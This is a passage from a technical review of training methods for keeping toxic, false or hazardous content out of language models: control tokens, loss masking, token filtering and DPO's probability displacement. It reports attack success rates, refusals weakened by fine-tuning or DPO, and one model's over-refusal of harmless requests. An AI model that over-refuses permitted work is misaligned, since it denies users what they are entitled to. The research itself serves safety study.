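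Korbak and colleagues regard this as an advantage, because the model can learn from the whole corpus without imitating all of it. Their GLUE scores support this only weakly, since the scores for conditional training and filtering differ by about as much as scores from repeated runs. Minder and colleagues provide better evidence. When they removed the loss on harmful documents but kept it on the comments, a 1.7-billion-parameter model followed the written values little better than an ordinary one did. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) cites earlier findings that models trained on less toxic text are worse at recognising toxicity.

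This reply is relevant only if the aim is avoidance. Even on this account, the model has not forgotten the content. The experiment also could not have detected disbelief, because insults are not factual claims, leaked phone numbers are usually correct, and badly formatted code still runs. If a fact-checker had marked the cake claim as bad, the model might have stopped stating it but still acted on it.

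A control token also doesn't tell the model what is wrong with a sentence. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) put each document's web domain in front of its text. Replacing each domain with a random string improved general test scores just as much, so the labels seem to work by grouping similar documents. For the model to disbelieve the bad claims, the good text would probably have to contradict them, as the question-and-answer texts did in Krasheninnikov and colleagues' experiment with reliable and unreliable tags.

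### Tagged pretraining on larger models

Studies of models 10 to 25 times larger have mostly found the same advantage of tags over filtering, although they measured attacks more than unprompted text. They did not retest unlikelihood or the two weighted objectives, so the rest of the ranking is still based on results from models with 124 million parameters.

In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) trained 1.7-billion-parameter models to predict a warning token. They inserted the token at random points in unsafe text, where it made up 5% of the length, and never in safe text. When the model generates text, their search method considers several continuations at each step and discards the half that the model rates most likely to be followed by the token.

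They measured how often attacks succeeded after instruction training and a further round of fine-tuning on school maths, which tends to weaken refusals:

| Pretraining data | Successful attacks |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered text | 38.8% |
| Safest text only | 43.8% |
| Safest text, plus unsafe text rewritten with context | 33.6% |
| The same, plus refusals | 25.1% |
| The same, plus moral education | 20.0% |
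| The same, plus warning tokens and the search method | 8.4% |

Filtering alone made the model easier to attack, although it was one of the better methods in Korbak and colleagues' experiments. Maini and colleagues think this is because a model that has never seen unsafe text does not learn how to respond to it. More of the improvement came from rewritten and explanatory text than from the token. When they added the token only during instruction training, after standard pretraining, attacks succeeded about 30% of the time. That model also seems to have lacked the rewritten text, so the difference is not due to the token's timing alone.

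Some of the finished model's safety may also come from refusing too much. Minder and colleagues found that it refused 33.2% of harmless requests in their tests, compared with 13.6 to 17.2% for their own models. Maini and colleagues had not found this problem on a different test.

In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) used the same methods but introduced them at different points in a 600-billion-token run. With the search method, the models were safest when the interventions began at the start. With ordinary sampling, training on safe text for the first 20 to 60% of the run worked better. Models trained only on safe text were the least safe before instruction training. These results fit those of Korbak and colleagues, who always used the good token when generating text. Early tags seem to be most useful when the developer keeps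 using them.

A model that relies on tags performs worse when they are absent. When all its training text included a web domain, Gao and colleagues' 1.6-billion-parameter model averaged 50.3% on general tests without a domain in the prompt, compared with 55.7% for an ordinary model. Leaving the domains out of the last 10% of training raised the average to 56.7%. Starting the text with Wikipedia's domain still made the model's output several times less toxic than an ordinary model's output without a prompt.

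A label can also come after the text. In *Beyond Safe Data* (2026), a small classifier labels each segment as safe or unsafe, and an end-of-document token follows each unsafe label. The model learns to check what it has just written and stop if it is unsafe. But it predicts each segment before seeing the label, so the loss trains it to write unsafe text just as it does safe text, and the first unsafe segment appears before the model stops.

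Filtering is still useful for keeping a model from learning specific material. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports that adding documents about well-behaved AI systems improved behaviour more than filtering out discussion of badly behaved ones, but it also cites earlier work in which strict filtering left models ignorant of chosen technical subjects. Control tokens cannot do this, because the model still trains on the dangerous text.

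Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable by Design*, address the weakness that the list of email addresses exposed. When a model has to infer what kind of text it is writing, its prediction is an average over the possible kinds f:

p(x_t | x_<t) = Σ_f p(x_t | x_<t, f) · p(f | x_<t)

Whoever writes the prompt can shift the last factor, because a control token at the start is only part of the context and later text can outweigh it. Castillo and colleagues therefore replaced the good and bad tokens with 844 features of the coming text and fed them to the model through a separate channel that the prompt cannot alter.

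They steered a 3-billion-parameter model's replies towards a concept while another model added text to the prompt to try to remove that concept. The concept kept 92% of its original strength, compared with 73% in a similar-sized model that received a list of features in its prompt. When the attackers could optimise the prompt's internal representation directly, the figure was 81%, compared with 33 to 42% for two models that took their instructions in the prompt. These tests measured whether a wanted concept stayed in the reply, so they are only indirect evidence about keeping unwanted content out.

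The extra control adds a lot of computation. Castillo and colleagues estimate that labelling enough text to train without repetition would take about half as much computation as the pretraining itself, whereas Korbak and colleagues expected scoring to add little. Instead of labelling that much text, Castillo and colleagues reused a smaller dataset almost ten times, and they blame this repetition for their model's slightly lower scores on general tests.

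## Keeping unwanted text in context while leaving it out of the loss

Conditional training teaches a model to write bad text after a token that marks it as bad, while filtering can leave a model worse at recognising such text. *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data* (Wang, Finlayson and colleagues, 2025) proposes an intermediate approach, SLUNG (Selective Loss to Understand but Not Generate). The risky text stays in the model's context, but the loss never rewards the model for predicting it.

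A classifier first marks each token as high-risk (l_i = 1) or low-risk (l_i = 0). The loss on a document is then

L = −Σ_i [(1 − l_i) · log p(x_i | x_<i) + l_i · f(x_i)]

Low-risk tokens get the ordinary next-token loss. In the masked version, f is zero, so high-risk tokens contribute nothing to the loss. In the unlikelihood version, f is log(1 − p), which gives the penalty described earlier. Masking therefore leaves a high-risk token's logit unchanged at that position, while unlikelihood lowers it.

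Loss masking is already routine in chat training, as in the runs where Slocum and colleagues left out the user's turns.

### How a masked token still changes the weights

Models pass information between positions through attention. In each layer, the model computes a list of numbers v_j, called a value, for every token j. A later position t then collects a weighted sum of these values:

o_t = Σ_j a_tj · v_j

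The weights a_tj sum to 1 and determine how much position t draws on token j. Suppose a training document reads "Your brother is an idiot, so I blocked him", and the loss skips "idiot". Training then works as follows:

1. The model computes a value for "idiot", as it does for any other token.
2. When the model predicts "blocked", attention mixes that value into the hidden state.
3. The loss on "blocked" produces a gradient, which flows back to the masked token's value. Adding up all later positions that have a loss, this gradient is Σ_t a_tj · ∂L/∂o_t.
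4. Gradient descent adjusts the weights that computed the value, so that "idiot" becomes a better clue to what people write after it.

The model therefore learns something about what the insult means without being trained to write it. *EKLAV* (2026) makes the same point about masked reasoning text, which has no loss of its own but still receives gradients from the loss on the answer.

This also means that masked text can do harm. In *Decoupling Token Roles in Autoregressive Pretraining*, Yuan, Lin and colleagues (2026) replaced about 10% of the words in a training corpus with wrong but plausible ones. Masking the loss at exactly those positions undid none of the damage to the model's predictions. The masked model was slightly worse than the unmasked one for GPT-2 and about the same for SmolLM2. This may be partly because masking also removed a tenth of the training targets.

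Adding a learned flag to the input at the same positions, while keeping the full loss, undid about 40% of the damage in both models. The flag marks which words the model should distrust when predicting later ones, which a loss mask cannot do. The wrong words were isolated in otherwise sound text, so the result may not fully apply to a document that is false throughout. But it suggests that masking the sentence "Cakes bake at 450 °F" is not enough if the next sentence is an instruction to set the dial to 232 °C, because the model would still learn to predict the consequence from the claim.

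### Reading toxic text without learning to write it

Wang and colleagues tested SLUNG on OLMo 1B, an open model whose developers had filtered its training text for toxicity. They took a version from near the end of pretraining and reran the last 4 billion tokens of training, replacing some documents with Reddit posts that had failed the toxicity filter. The posts contained about 212 million tokens, which a classifier sorted by sentence into 97 million non-toxic, 81 million possibly toxic and 34 million definitely toxic.

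The table shows how each model treated these groups, along with its perplexity on harmless Reddit text it had not seen:

| Model | Non-toxic | Possibly toxic | Definitely toxic | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original OLMo 1B | Absent | Absent | Absent | 18.78 |
| Low-risk baseline | Trained | Absent | Absent | 17.19 |
| Toxic baseline | Trained | Trained | Trained | 17.41 |
| Masked SLUNG | Trained | Masked | Masked | 17.14 |
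| Unlikelihood SLUNG | Trained | Trained | Penalised | 17.91 |

To test generation, the researchers had each model continue 2,000 prompts from a collection designed to draw out toxic text, and scored the continuations with Perspective API, a separate classifier. To test recognition, they trained linear probes on each model's last-layer activations to tell toxic comments from harmless ones.

The toxic baseline generated by far the most toxic text. The original model generated the least but was the worst at recognising toxicity, and adding only non-toxic Reddit sentences did not improve its recognition. Both versions of SLUNG recognised toxicity better than the toxic baseline while generating much less of it. It is unclear why leaving text out of the loss would improve recognition. SLUNG's advantage over the baselines remained after instruction tuning.

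Masking did not stop toxic output completely. In shorter runs with 20 to 320 million toxic tokens, a larger amount of toxic text made the masked model better at recognizing toxicity but also made its output somewhat more toxic. This increase was much smaller than the toxic baseline's.

The unlikelihood version was worse than the masking version at predicting harmless Reddit text, with a perplexity of 17.91 against 17.14. The two did not differ meaningfully on ordinary pretraining text. The penalty probably pushed the model away from Reddit's style in general. Wang and colleagues had limited the penalty to definitely toxic sentences because extending it to possibly toxic ones slightly degraded the model.

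### Describing authors without naming them

In a second experiment, the researchers wanted a model to learn facts about people without producing their names, as a stand-in for learning from copyrighted text without reproducing it. They used TOFU, a set of questions and answers about invented authors, so the model could not have known the facts beforehand. They fine-tuned OLMo 1B on the answers alone and marked the authors' names as high-risk. Then they asked the questions, which contained the names, and had GPT-4o judge the replies:

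| Training | Replies with an author's name | Fully correct | Partially correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 3.5% | 15.5% |
| Full answers | 34.3% | 28.2% | 51.4% |
| Masked SLUNG | 4.1% | 20.8% | 44.0% |
| Unlikelihood SLUNG | 1.5% | 22.3% | 43.6% |

The masked model linked the facts to names it was never trained to write. When asked what Roshni Rahman was best known for, it answered that "she" was known for writing chick lit. Masking reduced the number of fully correct answers by about a quarter.

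The model trained with the mask used names far less often than the untrained one, which often copied them from the question. Wang and colleagues conclude that removing the incentive to write a name is enough to discourage it. However, zero loss on the names cannot by itself make them less likely than they were before training. A likely explanation is that the mask removed every example in which a name was the right next word, but left those in which the right word was "she" or "critics". Training on these words lowers the probability of every other word in the same position, including names. If this is right, masking suppresses a word only where the remaining text supplies an alternative.

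The experiment is good evidence that the models avoid the names, but it does not show that they forgot them, because the researchers did not press the models for the names or retrain them briefly to see whether the names came back.

### Masking a false claim and training on the denial

Suppose a document reads "Cakes are baked at 450 °F. This is false." The developer masks the first sentence, c, and trains on the second. The loss is

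L = −log p(This | c) − log p(is | c, This) − log p(false | c, This is)

No term in the loss rewards the model for writing "450". Ordinary training on a denial also made "450" more probable in the plain context. When the unwanted text is left out of the loss, that probability hardly changes if only the output weights change, because "450" is never a target and the model gives it little probability at any position where the loss is computed.

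The loss rewards writing "false" after the claim. Suppose that after "This is", the model gives "true" a probability of 0.5, "common" 0.3 and "false" 0.2. Suppose also that these probabilities are the same after a sentence that gives the correct figure, 350 °F, and that the two contexts have an overlap of 0.8, since they differ only in the number. The table shows how one step with η = 1 changes the probabilities in both contexts.

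| Next word | Before | After the 450 claim | After the 350 claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| true | 0.500 | 0.312 | 0.353 |
| common | 0.300 | 0.229 | 0.248 |
| false | 0.200 | 0.459 | 0.399 |

The step also makes the model more likely to deny the true claim. A model could reduce this loss by writing "This is false" after any statement about baking. To prevent this, the training data would also need true statements followed by "This is true". If the warning came before the claim instead of after it, masking the claim would leave only the warning to train on, and the model would have to predict the warning before reading what was wrong.

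A model trained this way would probably not deny the claim unprompted. This is an inference, since Wang and colleagues did not test masked false claims followed by a denial. If a user asserts that cakes bake at 450 °F, or asks whether they do, the claim is in the context and the model may well call it false. If the user asks how hot the oven should be, nothing in the context triggers the denial, and the loss has not trained the model to answer "350". A model that had already learned 450 would probably keep giving that answer and acting on it.

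Three similar experiments support this inference. The closest is Kosireddy and Lucas (2025), *Empirical Evaluation of Loss Masking to Selectively Prevent Memorization*, which used the smallest GPT-2 model. They inserted the phrase "milk represent particular" into 100 emails and ended each email with a sentence saying that someone had modified it. When prompted with the phrase, the model trained with the phrase masked wrote the closing sentence in 89% of samples, compared with 75% for the model trained without masking. In 100 unprompted samples, the masked model never wrote the phrase, while the unmasked model wrote it in 6%. The masked model had learned to react to the phrase, as the cake model would learn to react to the claim.

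Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues (2026), in *Unmasking the Secret Code*, studied what a model stores when the context already supplies the answer. They fine-tuned GPT-OSS-20B to sort bank customers' queries by purpose, and some of the training outputs also had to include a four-digit code. The loss covered only the output, not the query. In some runs the code was also visible in the query, and in others they blanked it out there.

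They then hid the code and ranked it among all 10,000 possibilities by the probability the model gave it. When the query had shown the code during training, the correct code's median rank was still worse than 4,000th after 64 repetitions, not much better than chance. When they had blanked it out during training, the correct code typically ranked first after 16 repetitions. The model trained with the code visible had learned to copy it from the query, and it also copied any new code the researchers substituted.

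If the model can work out a denial by reading the claim, training on that denial may likewise have little effect when the claim is not in context. A document that goes on to say "The right temperature is 350 °F" should teach more, because the model cannot get that figure from the masked claim. But the model would then be learning from an ordinary true sentence, and the masked claim would contribute little.

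The third piece of evidence is the earlier result from Minder and colleagues, who gained little when they masked the loss on harmful documents and kept it on the comments judging them.

### Can masked text still leak?

Kosireddy and Lucas also added the same invented signature to 100 emails. When prompted with the signature's opening, the ordinary model completed it every time and the masked model never did. This is strong evidence that masking prevents word-for-word copying, at least in a small model.

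Results with real data are less clear. In *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on German hospital reports in which patients' and doctors' names appeared only in the inputs, never in the training targets. They gave each model the text leading up to a name, plus the name's first letter. In one run, Llama 3.2 1B completed 25 names correctly before fine-tuning and 91 after, though the number of different names stayed at 15. For Llama 3.1 8B, the number of correct completions fell from 83 to 48. A model can therefore become better at producing text even when that text is left out of the targets.

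*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* gives the most direct comparison between masking text and removing it. The researchers tried to keep medical knowledge, a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge, out of models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters while preserving knowledge of related biology. They used a classifier to mark medical tokens throughout the pretraining text. For one set of models, they kept these tokens in the context but left them out of the loss. For another, they replaced the tokens with a placeholder.

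The largest model trained with placeholders predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 7,000 times less computation. Dropping whole documents was equivalent to only about a 30-fold reduction in computation, and it removed more biology knowledge for the same loss of medical knowledge.

The researchers then fine-tuned the largest models on medical text until they matched an unfiltered model. The masked model needed about three times as much text as a model treated with RMU, an unlearning method, and the placeholder model needed 13 times as much as the RMU model, so the knowledge was hardest to restore in the placeholder model. A developer who wants a model to forget the knowledge is therefore better off removing the text from the context as well.

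Removal also harmed refusals less than one might expect. After training to refuse medical questions, the placeholder model refused them about twice as often as an unfiltered model, and the masked model refused slightly less often than the unfiltered one. The researchers suggest that a model can refuse a whole field just by noticing unfamiliar words. Toxic text mostly uses familiar words, so recognising it requires some experience of how people use them. The filtered models had trouble telling neurology from infectious disease, which fits this explanation.

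### Masking only the marker

Some recent methods keep the unwanted text in the loss and mask only a special token that marks it. In *Mark, Don't Erase*, Lee, Han and Yun (2026) put such a token before hazardous sentences about biology, then trained models to answer hazardous questions when the token was present and refuse them when it was absent. Qwen2.5-14B's accuracy on a hazardous biology test fell from 79.2% to 17.9%, with refusals counted as wrong, while its average on general tests fell only from 79.7% to 74.2%. Training on the refusals without the hazardous answers cut the general average to 47.9%, because the model also refused harmless questions.

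This method gets the model to withhold unwanted answers by teaching it those answers, so it would be a poor safeguard for a model whose weights are public. Lee and colleagues assume the developer controls access to both the weights and the token.

*Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) tested the effect of masking the marker in a 120-billion-parameter model. When the model was later fine-tuned on risky advice, it was much safer if the earlier training had masked the marker than if that training had taught the model to predict it. The reason is not yet understood.

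### When the classifier is wrong

All these methods depend on marking the right text. If the classifier misses a toxic sentence, SLUNG trains the model to write it, as it would any other text. If the classifier flags a harmless sentence, the masked version only loses some training text, but the unlikelihood version trains the model not to write that sentence. False claims would be harder to mark than toxic or medical text because their wording often gives no sign that they are false. For example, "Bake at 450 °F" may be wrong in one recipe but is good advice for some breads.

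*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* randomly flipped some of its classifier's labels and found that the first small increases in error did the most damage. Flagging text more aggressively could compensate by removing more of the medical knowledge, but it made the models worse at everything else. Lee and colleagues faced a similar tradeoff, since marking fewer sentences left their model better at answering hazardous questions and marking more made it worse at ordinary virology.

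*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) cites a classifier for hazardous biology that caught 98% of the relevant text, but more than half of what it flagged was harmless. The paper's method tolerates missed labels better than filtering does. It reserves a small part of the network for the unwanted subject, and text labelled as being about that subject updates only the reserved part. Text confidently labelled as harmless trains the rest of the network with the reserved part switched off, and text with an uncertain label trains the whole network. After training, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero.

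In a test of removing Spanish from a bilingual model, unlabeled Spanish stories still mostly updated the reserved part of the model, so deleting that part removed much of what the model had learned from them. Filtering became much less effective when it missed even a few Spanish stories. The method also worked better than filtering at removing biology from a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia, although it needed about 6% more computation to reach the same general ability.

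## Preference pairs and the fall in probability of both answers

Preference training doesn't need anyone to mark which text is bad, as masking and labelling do, but only which of two answers is better. Each example, called a preference pair, is a prompt with two answers, one of which a person or another model has marked as better. Developers used to train a separate reward model on these comparisons and then improve the language model by reinforcement learning. In 2023, Rafailov and colleagues introduced direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the language model directly on the pairs.

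DPO seems well suited to negated content, because the worse answer can contain the false claim and the better one can correct it. But training often makes both answers less likely, and the lost probability can go to an answer nobody wanted.

### A loss that measures only the gap

For a prompt x with a better answer y⁺ and a worse answer y⁻, the loss is

L = −log σ(β · [log p(y⁺|x)/p_ref(y⁺|x) − log p(y⁻|x)/p_ref(y⁻|x)])

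Here σ is the sigmoid function and p_ref is the probability under the reference model. The constant β is often about 0.1. The formula is based on the Bradley–Terry model, which *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) describes. In that model, the chance that a judge prefers one answer to another is the sigmoid of the difference between their rewards. DPO defines an answer's reward as β times the increase in its log-probability over the reference model.

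The quantity in square brackets is the gap. A training step pushes log p(y⁺) up and log p(y⁻) down with equal strength, β·σ(−β·gap), so both pushes weaken as the gap grows.

Suppose both answers start with a log-probability of −2, and training moves the better one to −4 and the worse one to −9. The gap grows from 0 to 5, and with β at 0.1 the loss falls from 0.693 to 0.474. But the better answer's probability also drops, from 0.135 to 0.018. The two answers' combined probability falls from 27% to less than 2%, and the loss has no term for which other outputs gain the difference.

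Researchers use the term "likelihood displacement" for a fall in the probability of the better answer. It is common enough that *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* cites eleven earlier papers on it. The paper describes DPO as tending to drive the probability of both answers to zero.

### One prompt and one-word answers

Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, reduced the problem to its simplest form. They showed a model a statement and asked whether it was something the model would say, expecting a single word in reply. After a short round of ordinary fine-tuning on such replies, they trained the model with DPO on one prompt for 100 steps. They repeated this with up to ten different prompts for each pair of words. The table shows the largest fall in the better word's probability at any point in training, averaged over the runs:

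| Model | Better | Worse | Largest fall | Notable words that gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes | No | 0.96 → 0.27 | Variants of "Yes" |
| OLMo-1B | No | Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | A variant of "No"; "Yes" |
| Gemma-2B | Yes | No | 0.99 → 0.77 | Variants of "Yes" |
| Gemma-2B | No | Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | Variants of "No"; "yes", "Yeah" |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes | No | 0.99 → 0.03 | Variants of "Yes" |
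| Llama-3-8B | Sure | Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | Variants of "Sure"; "Maybe", "No", "Never" |

The variants differ only in capitals or a leading space, so losing probability to them does no harm. When the preferred and rejected words had opposite meanings, only these variants made notable gains. When the two words were close in meaning, some of the probability went to words that meant the opposite of the preferred word.

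The swing to the opposite meaning was brief. After five steps of training OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "Yes" had risen by 0.40 on average. By step 25, the largest gains were in variants of "No", and "Yes" was no longer among the top three in any run. The other two models had also recovered by then. However, developers often train on each pair only once or a few times, so training may end before the model recovers.

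The two factors of each logit, the token's output weights w and the hidden state h, explain why both probabilities can fall. For one-word answers, the gap between the two log-probabilities depends only on the difference between the two logits. If only the output weights change, DPO raises the better word's logit, lowers the worse word's by the same amount and leaves the others unchanged, as the contrastive token loss does. Razin and colleagues prove that the better word can't lose probability in this case.

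The fall in both probabilities therefore requires a change in the hidden state h. Training moves h in the direction w⁺ − w⁻, which changes the logit of every token i in proportion to w_i · (w⁺ − w⁻).

Imagine that the output weights had only one dimension, which measured agreement. "Never" is at −2, "No" at −1 and "Yes" at +1. Preferring "No" to "Never" moves h in the direction −1 − (−2) = +1. One unit of movement has this effect:

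| Word | Output weight | Change in logit | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | −2 | −2 | 0.050 | 0.011 |
| No | −1 | −1 | 0.850 | 0.529 |
| Yes | +1 | +1 | 0.100 | 0.460 |

The loss is lower because the gap between "No" and "Never" has widened. But "Yes" gains the most probability, because it lies further along the direction from "Never" to "No".

Real output weights have thousands of dimensions, and changes to them raise the probability of "No", so whether it rises or falls overall depends on which effect is stronger. In all six combinations in the first table, the part of w⁺ − w⁻ at right angles to w⁺ was longer than the part along it. The hidden state therefore moved mostly in directions other than towards the better word, which supports this explanation.

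### How similar answers cost a model its refusals

For longer answers, Razin and colleagues derived a similarity score from the hidden states. Let S⁺ be the sum of the hidden states from which the model predicts each token of the better answer, and S⁻ the same sum for the worse one. The score, called CHES (centered hidden embedding similarity), is

CHES = S⁺ · S⁻ − S⁺ · S⁺

A higher score means that the model represents the two answers more similarly, and the theory predicts that the better answer's probability will then fall further.

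The researchers tested this on UltraFeedback, a public set of preference pairs. They ranked the pairs by score, took groups of 512 from five points in the ranking, and trained a model on each group separately. The higher a group's score, the more the probability of its better answers fell, and in the lowest-scoring group that probability rose. The number of edits needed to turn one answer into the other, which earlier work had suggested as a warning sign, did not predict the fall.

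The score also depends on length. If every pair of hidden states had the same dot product c, a better answer of m tokens and a worse one of n tokens would score c·m·(n − m), which is positive when c is positive and the worse answer is longer. Dot products between hidden states are nearly always positive, and the highest-scoring pairs often had a longer worse answer.

*Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) offers a related explanation, which it calls semantic spillover. A training step on one answer also changes the probability of answers with a similar meaning, but has little effect on the probability of unrelated answers.

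The most serious result in Razin and colleagues' paper is that training two models to refuse more unsafe requests made them refuse fewer. The models, Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, already refused most such requests. Each model generated two answers to every unsafe prompt, and a judge model labeled refusals as better. For over 70% of the prompts, both answers were refusals, so a reward model ranked them. After one pass of DPO, Gemma's refusal rate on the training prompts had fallen from 80.5% to 54.8%, and Llama's from 74.4% to 33.4%. The rates fell by similar amounts on new prompts.

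This resembles the training on "No" and "Never". When both answers are refusals, the direction from one to the other may lead towards compliance. The models had written all the answers themselves, so on-policy answers do not prevent the problem.

The filter that Razin and colleagues propose keeps only the pairs with the lowest scores, adjusted for length. They kept 5%, which was fewer than 20 pairs. They compared this with adding a likelihood term for the better answer, and with replacing the pairs by refusals and harmful answers that people had labelled:

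| Training | Change in log-probability of better answers, Gemma | Same, Llama | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO on all pairs | −59.2 | −48.1 | Fell sharply |
| DPO plus likelihood term | +20.2 | +28.6 | Did not fall |
| DPO on human-labelled pairs | +54.6 | +24.9 | Did not fall |
| DPO on filtered pairs | −45.7 | −27.7 | Rose |

The filtered pairs raised refusals more than the likelihood term did, although the better answers still lost a lot of probability, presumably to other refusals. So a falling log-probability is a warning sign, but developers have to check what the model outputs instead.

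The filter discards most of the pairs. Keeping up to 15% of them worked about as well, but keeping more made refusals fall again. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) argues that pairs too similar for a loss based on the gap may still contain useful information. Its method searches for small perturbations that raise the better answer's likelihood and lower the worse one's.

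### A denial paired with a confirmation

Suppose the prompt asks whether cakes bake at 450 °F, and the pair ranks "No, that is false" above "Yes, that is true". The first words of the two answers have opposite meanings, so the one-word experiments suggest that any probability "No" loses will go to other ways of saying no.

A pair of two denials, such as "No, that is false" and "No, I doubt that", is riskier because training on such pairs could make a model less likely to deny the claim. A developer who samples both answers from a model that already denies the claim will get many of these pairs, just as Razin and colleagues got pairs of refusals.

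Even with the safer pair, training can lower the loss without making the model confirm the claim less often, because an answer's log-probability is the sum of its words' log-probabilities. Suppose the model begins with "Yes" half the time, and follows "Yes, that is" with "true" 80% of the time. If training cuts "true" to 1% in that position and changes nothing else, the gap between the two answers' log-probabilities grows by log(0.8/0.01), or 4.4. With β at 0.1, the loss falls from 0.693 to 0.498. The model would still confirm the claim half the time, but with different wording, such as "Yes, that is correct".

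In practice, training would change the probability of the first word too. A developer could also avoid the problem by using one-word answers. Razin and colleagues did not test denials of factual claims, so how much each word's probability would change is unknown.

### The squeezing effect

After "Yes, that is", the loss lowers the probability of "true" without directly raising that of any particular token, because the better answer never passes through that context. *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* (Ren and Sutherland, 2024) examines how this affects the other tokens. The update works like gradient ascent. With learning rate η, a step lowers the unwanted token's logit by η(1 − p_n) and raises every other token's logit by η·p_i, where p_n and p_i are the tokens' current probabilities. Among the other tokens, the one that was already most likely therefore gets the largest rise.

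Suppose a worse answer says that bakers set the oven to 450, and the model already considers that figure unlikely. One step with η = 1 gives:

| Token | Probability before | Change in logit | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 0.700 | +0.70 | 0.803 |
| 350 | 0.200 | +0.20 | 0.139 |
| 425 | 0.090 | +0.09 | 0.056 |
| 450 (pushed down) | 0.010 | −0.99 | 0.002 |

The unwanted figure started with a probability of only 0.01, yet the probability of 400, the model's top choice, rose by 0.10, mostly because the correct figure became less likely. An unlikelihood penalty would have raised 400 only to 0.701, because the penalty weakens as the unwanted token becomes unlikely.

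Ren and Sutherland call this the squeezing effect. They prove that, in a simple classifier, the penalised option always loses probability and the most likely of the other options always gains it. The remaining options also tend to lose probability when the model strongly favours one choice, and they lose more when the penalised option was already unlikely.

They then trained Pythia and Qwen1.5 models of up to 2.8 billion parameters on 5,000 preference pairs and tracked the probability of many kinds of answer. Nearly all became less likely during DPO, including paraphrases of the better answers. To find where the probability had gone, the researchers summed the log-probabilities of the model's top choice at each position. This sum rose from −113 to −63 over eight passes through the data. The top choices need not form a good answer, and the researchers suspect that the effect contributes to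 repetitive text.

The squeezing effect can't explain the one-word experiments. In those experiments, both answers follow the same context, so the upward and downward pushes cancel for every other word. Displacement therefore has at least two causes. Similar hidden states can make the better answer's probability fall along with the worse one's, and pushing down an unlikely answer can move probability to the output that was already most likely.

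The second cause suggests that the worse answers should be ones the model is fairly likely to give. On-policy answers meet this condition. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) extends the analysis to reinforcement learning, where the answers change at every step. Ren and Sutherland also tried fine-tuning the model on both the better and the worse answers before DPO. Before DPO, this model's replies were slightly worse than those of a normally trained model, but after four passes of DPO they won 69% of comparisons judged by GPT-3.5 and 60% of those judged by Claude 3 Haiku.

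This repair has a drawback for negated content, because the developer first has to train the model to state the false claim. If DPO then corrects only the direct answers, some of the implanted belief may remain.

*Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which studied models that handle both images and text, found that squeezing occurs when the worse answer is an "easy negative" that the model already rejects. DPO's updates weaken on such pairs, but often not enough to prevent squeezing. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) traces squeezing to directions in which the loss curves steeply, and reduces it with an existing training method that penalises such curvature.

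### Three changes to the loss

Developers can also change the loss so that it depends directly on the better answer's own probability. The simplest way is to add a next-token loss term for that answer, −λ·log p(y⁺|x), where λ sets the term's weight.

Pal and colleagues took a more selective approach in 2024 with DPO-Positive. It subtracts a penalty from the gap, but only when the better answer has become less likely than under the reference model:

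λ · max(0, log p_ref(y⁺|x) − log p(y⁺|x))

*DPO-Shift* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) instead reduced the weight on the worse answer by multiplying its term in the gap by a number f between 0 and 1.

The earlier example, in which the log-probabilities moved from −2 and −2 to −4 and −9, shows how these changes differ. With β at 0.1:

| Loss | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.693 | 0.474 |
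| DPO-Shift, f = 0.95 | 0.693 | 0.487 |
| DPO-Shift, f = 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.621 |
| DPO-Positive, λ = 5 | 0.693 | 0.974 |
| DPO plus likelihood, λ = 1 | 2.693 | 4.474 |

This move raises the loss under DPO-Positive and with the likelihood term. DPO-Shift only makes the loss fall by less. In this example, the loss would rise only if f were below about 0.29, and Yang and colleagues tested no value below 0.5.

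They found that a smaller f kept the better answers more likely, but the model ranked fewer pairs correctly. With f at 0.95, perplexity on the better answers was 4.5, compared with 19.0 for ordinary DPO.

The effect on reply quality was much smaller. On MT-Bench, a conversation test that another model marks out of 10, Llama 3 8B scored 6.51 after ordinary DPO, 6.44 with f at 0.95, 6.74 with f at 0.9, and 6.12 with f at 0.5. The best of 16 settings for Qwen2-7B scored 7.04, against 6.88 for DPO. Trying so many settings makes it likely that one will beat DPO by chance, so these gains are weak evidence. Setting f slightly above 1 made Llama produce unreadable text.

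Yang and colleagues also give a reason why weakening the push against the worse answer usually helps. For 71% of the UltraFeedback test pairs, the gradients of the two answers pointed in broadly similar directions, so lowering the probability of one answer also lowered the other's. In some pairs the answers hardly differ, and in one pair both the better and the worse answer were "Female."

If the better answer is a denial, such as "No, cakes do not bake at 450 °F", the added likelihood term is next-token training on that denial, which can make "450" more likely elsewhere. DPO-Positive also pushes up the probability of the denial whenever its penalty is active. A better answer that gives the true figure and leaves out the false one avoids this problem.

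Among newer proposals, *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* changes how DPO measures distance from the reference model, and *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) recasts the training as two nested optimisation problems. None of these changes specifies which other answers should gain or lose probability. Negative preference optimization, an unlearning method, omits the better answer.

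### Learning not to mention a named subject

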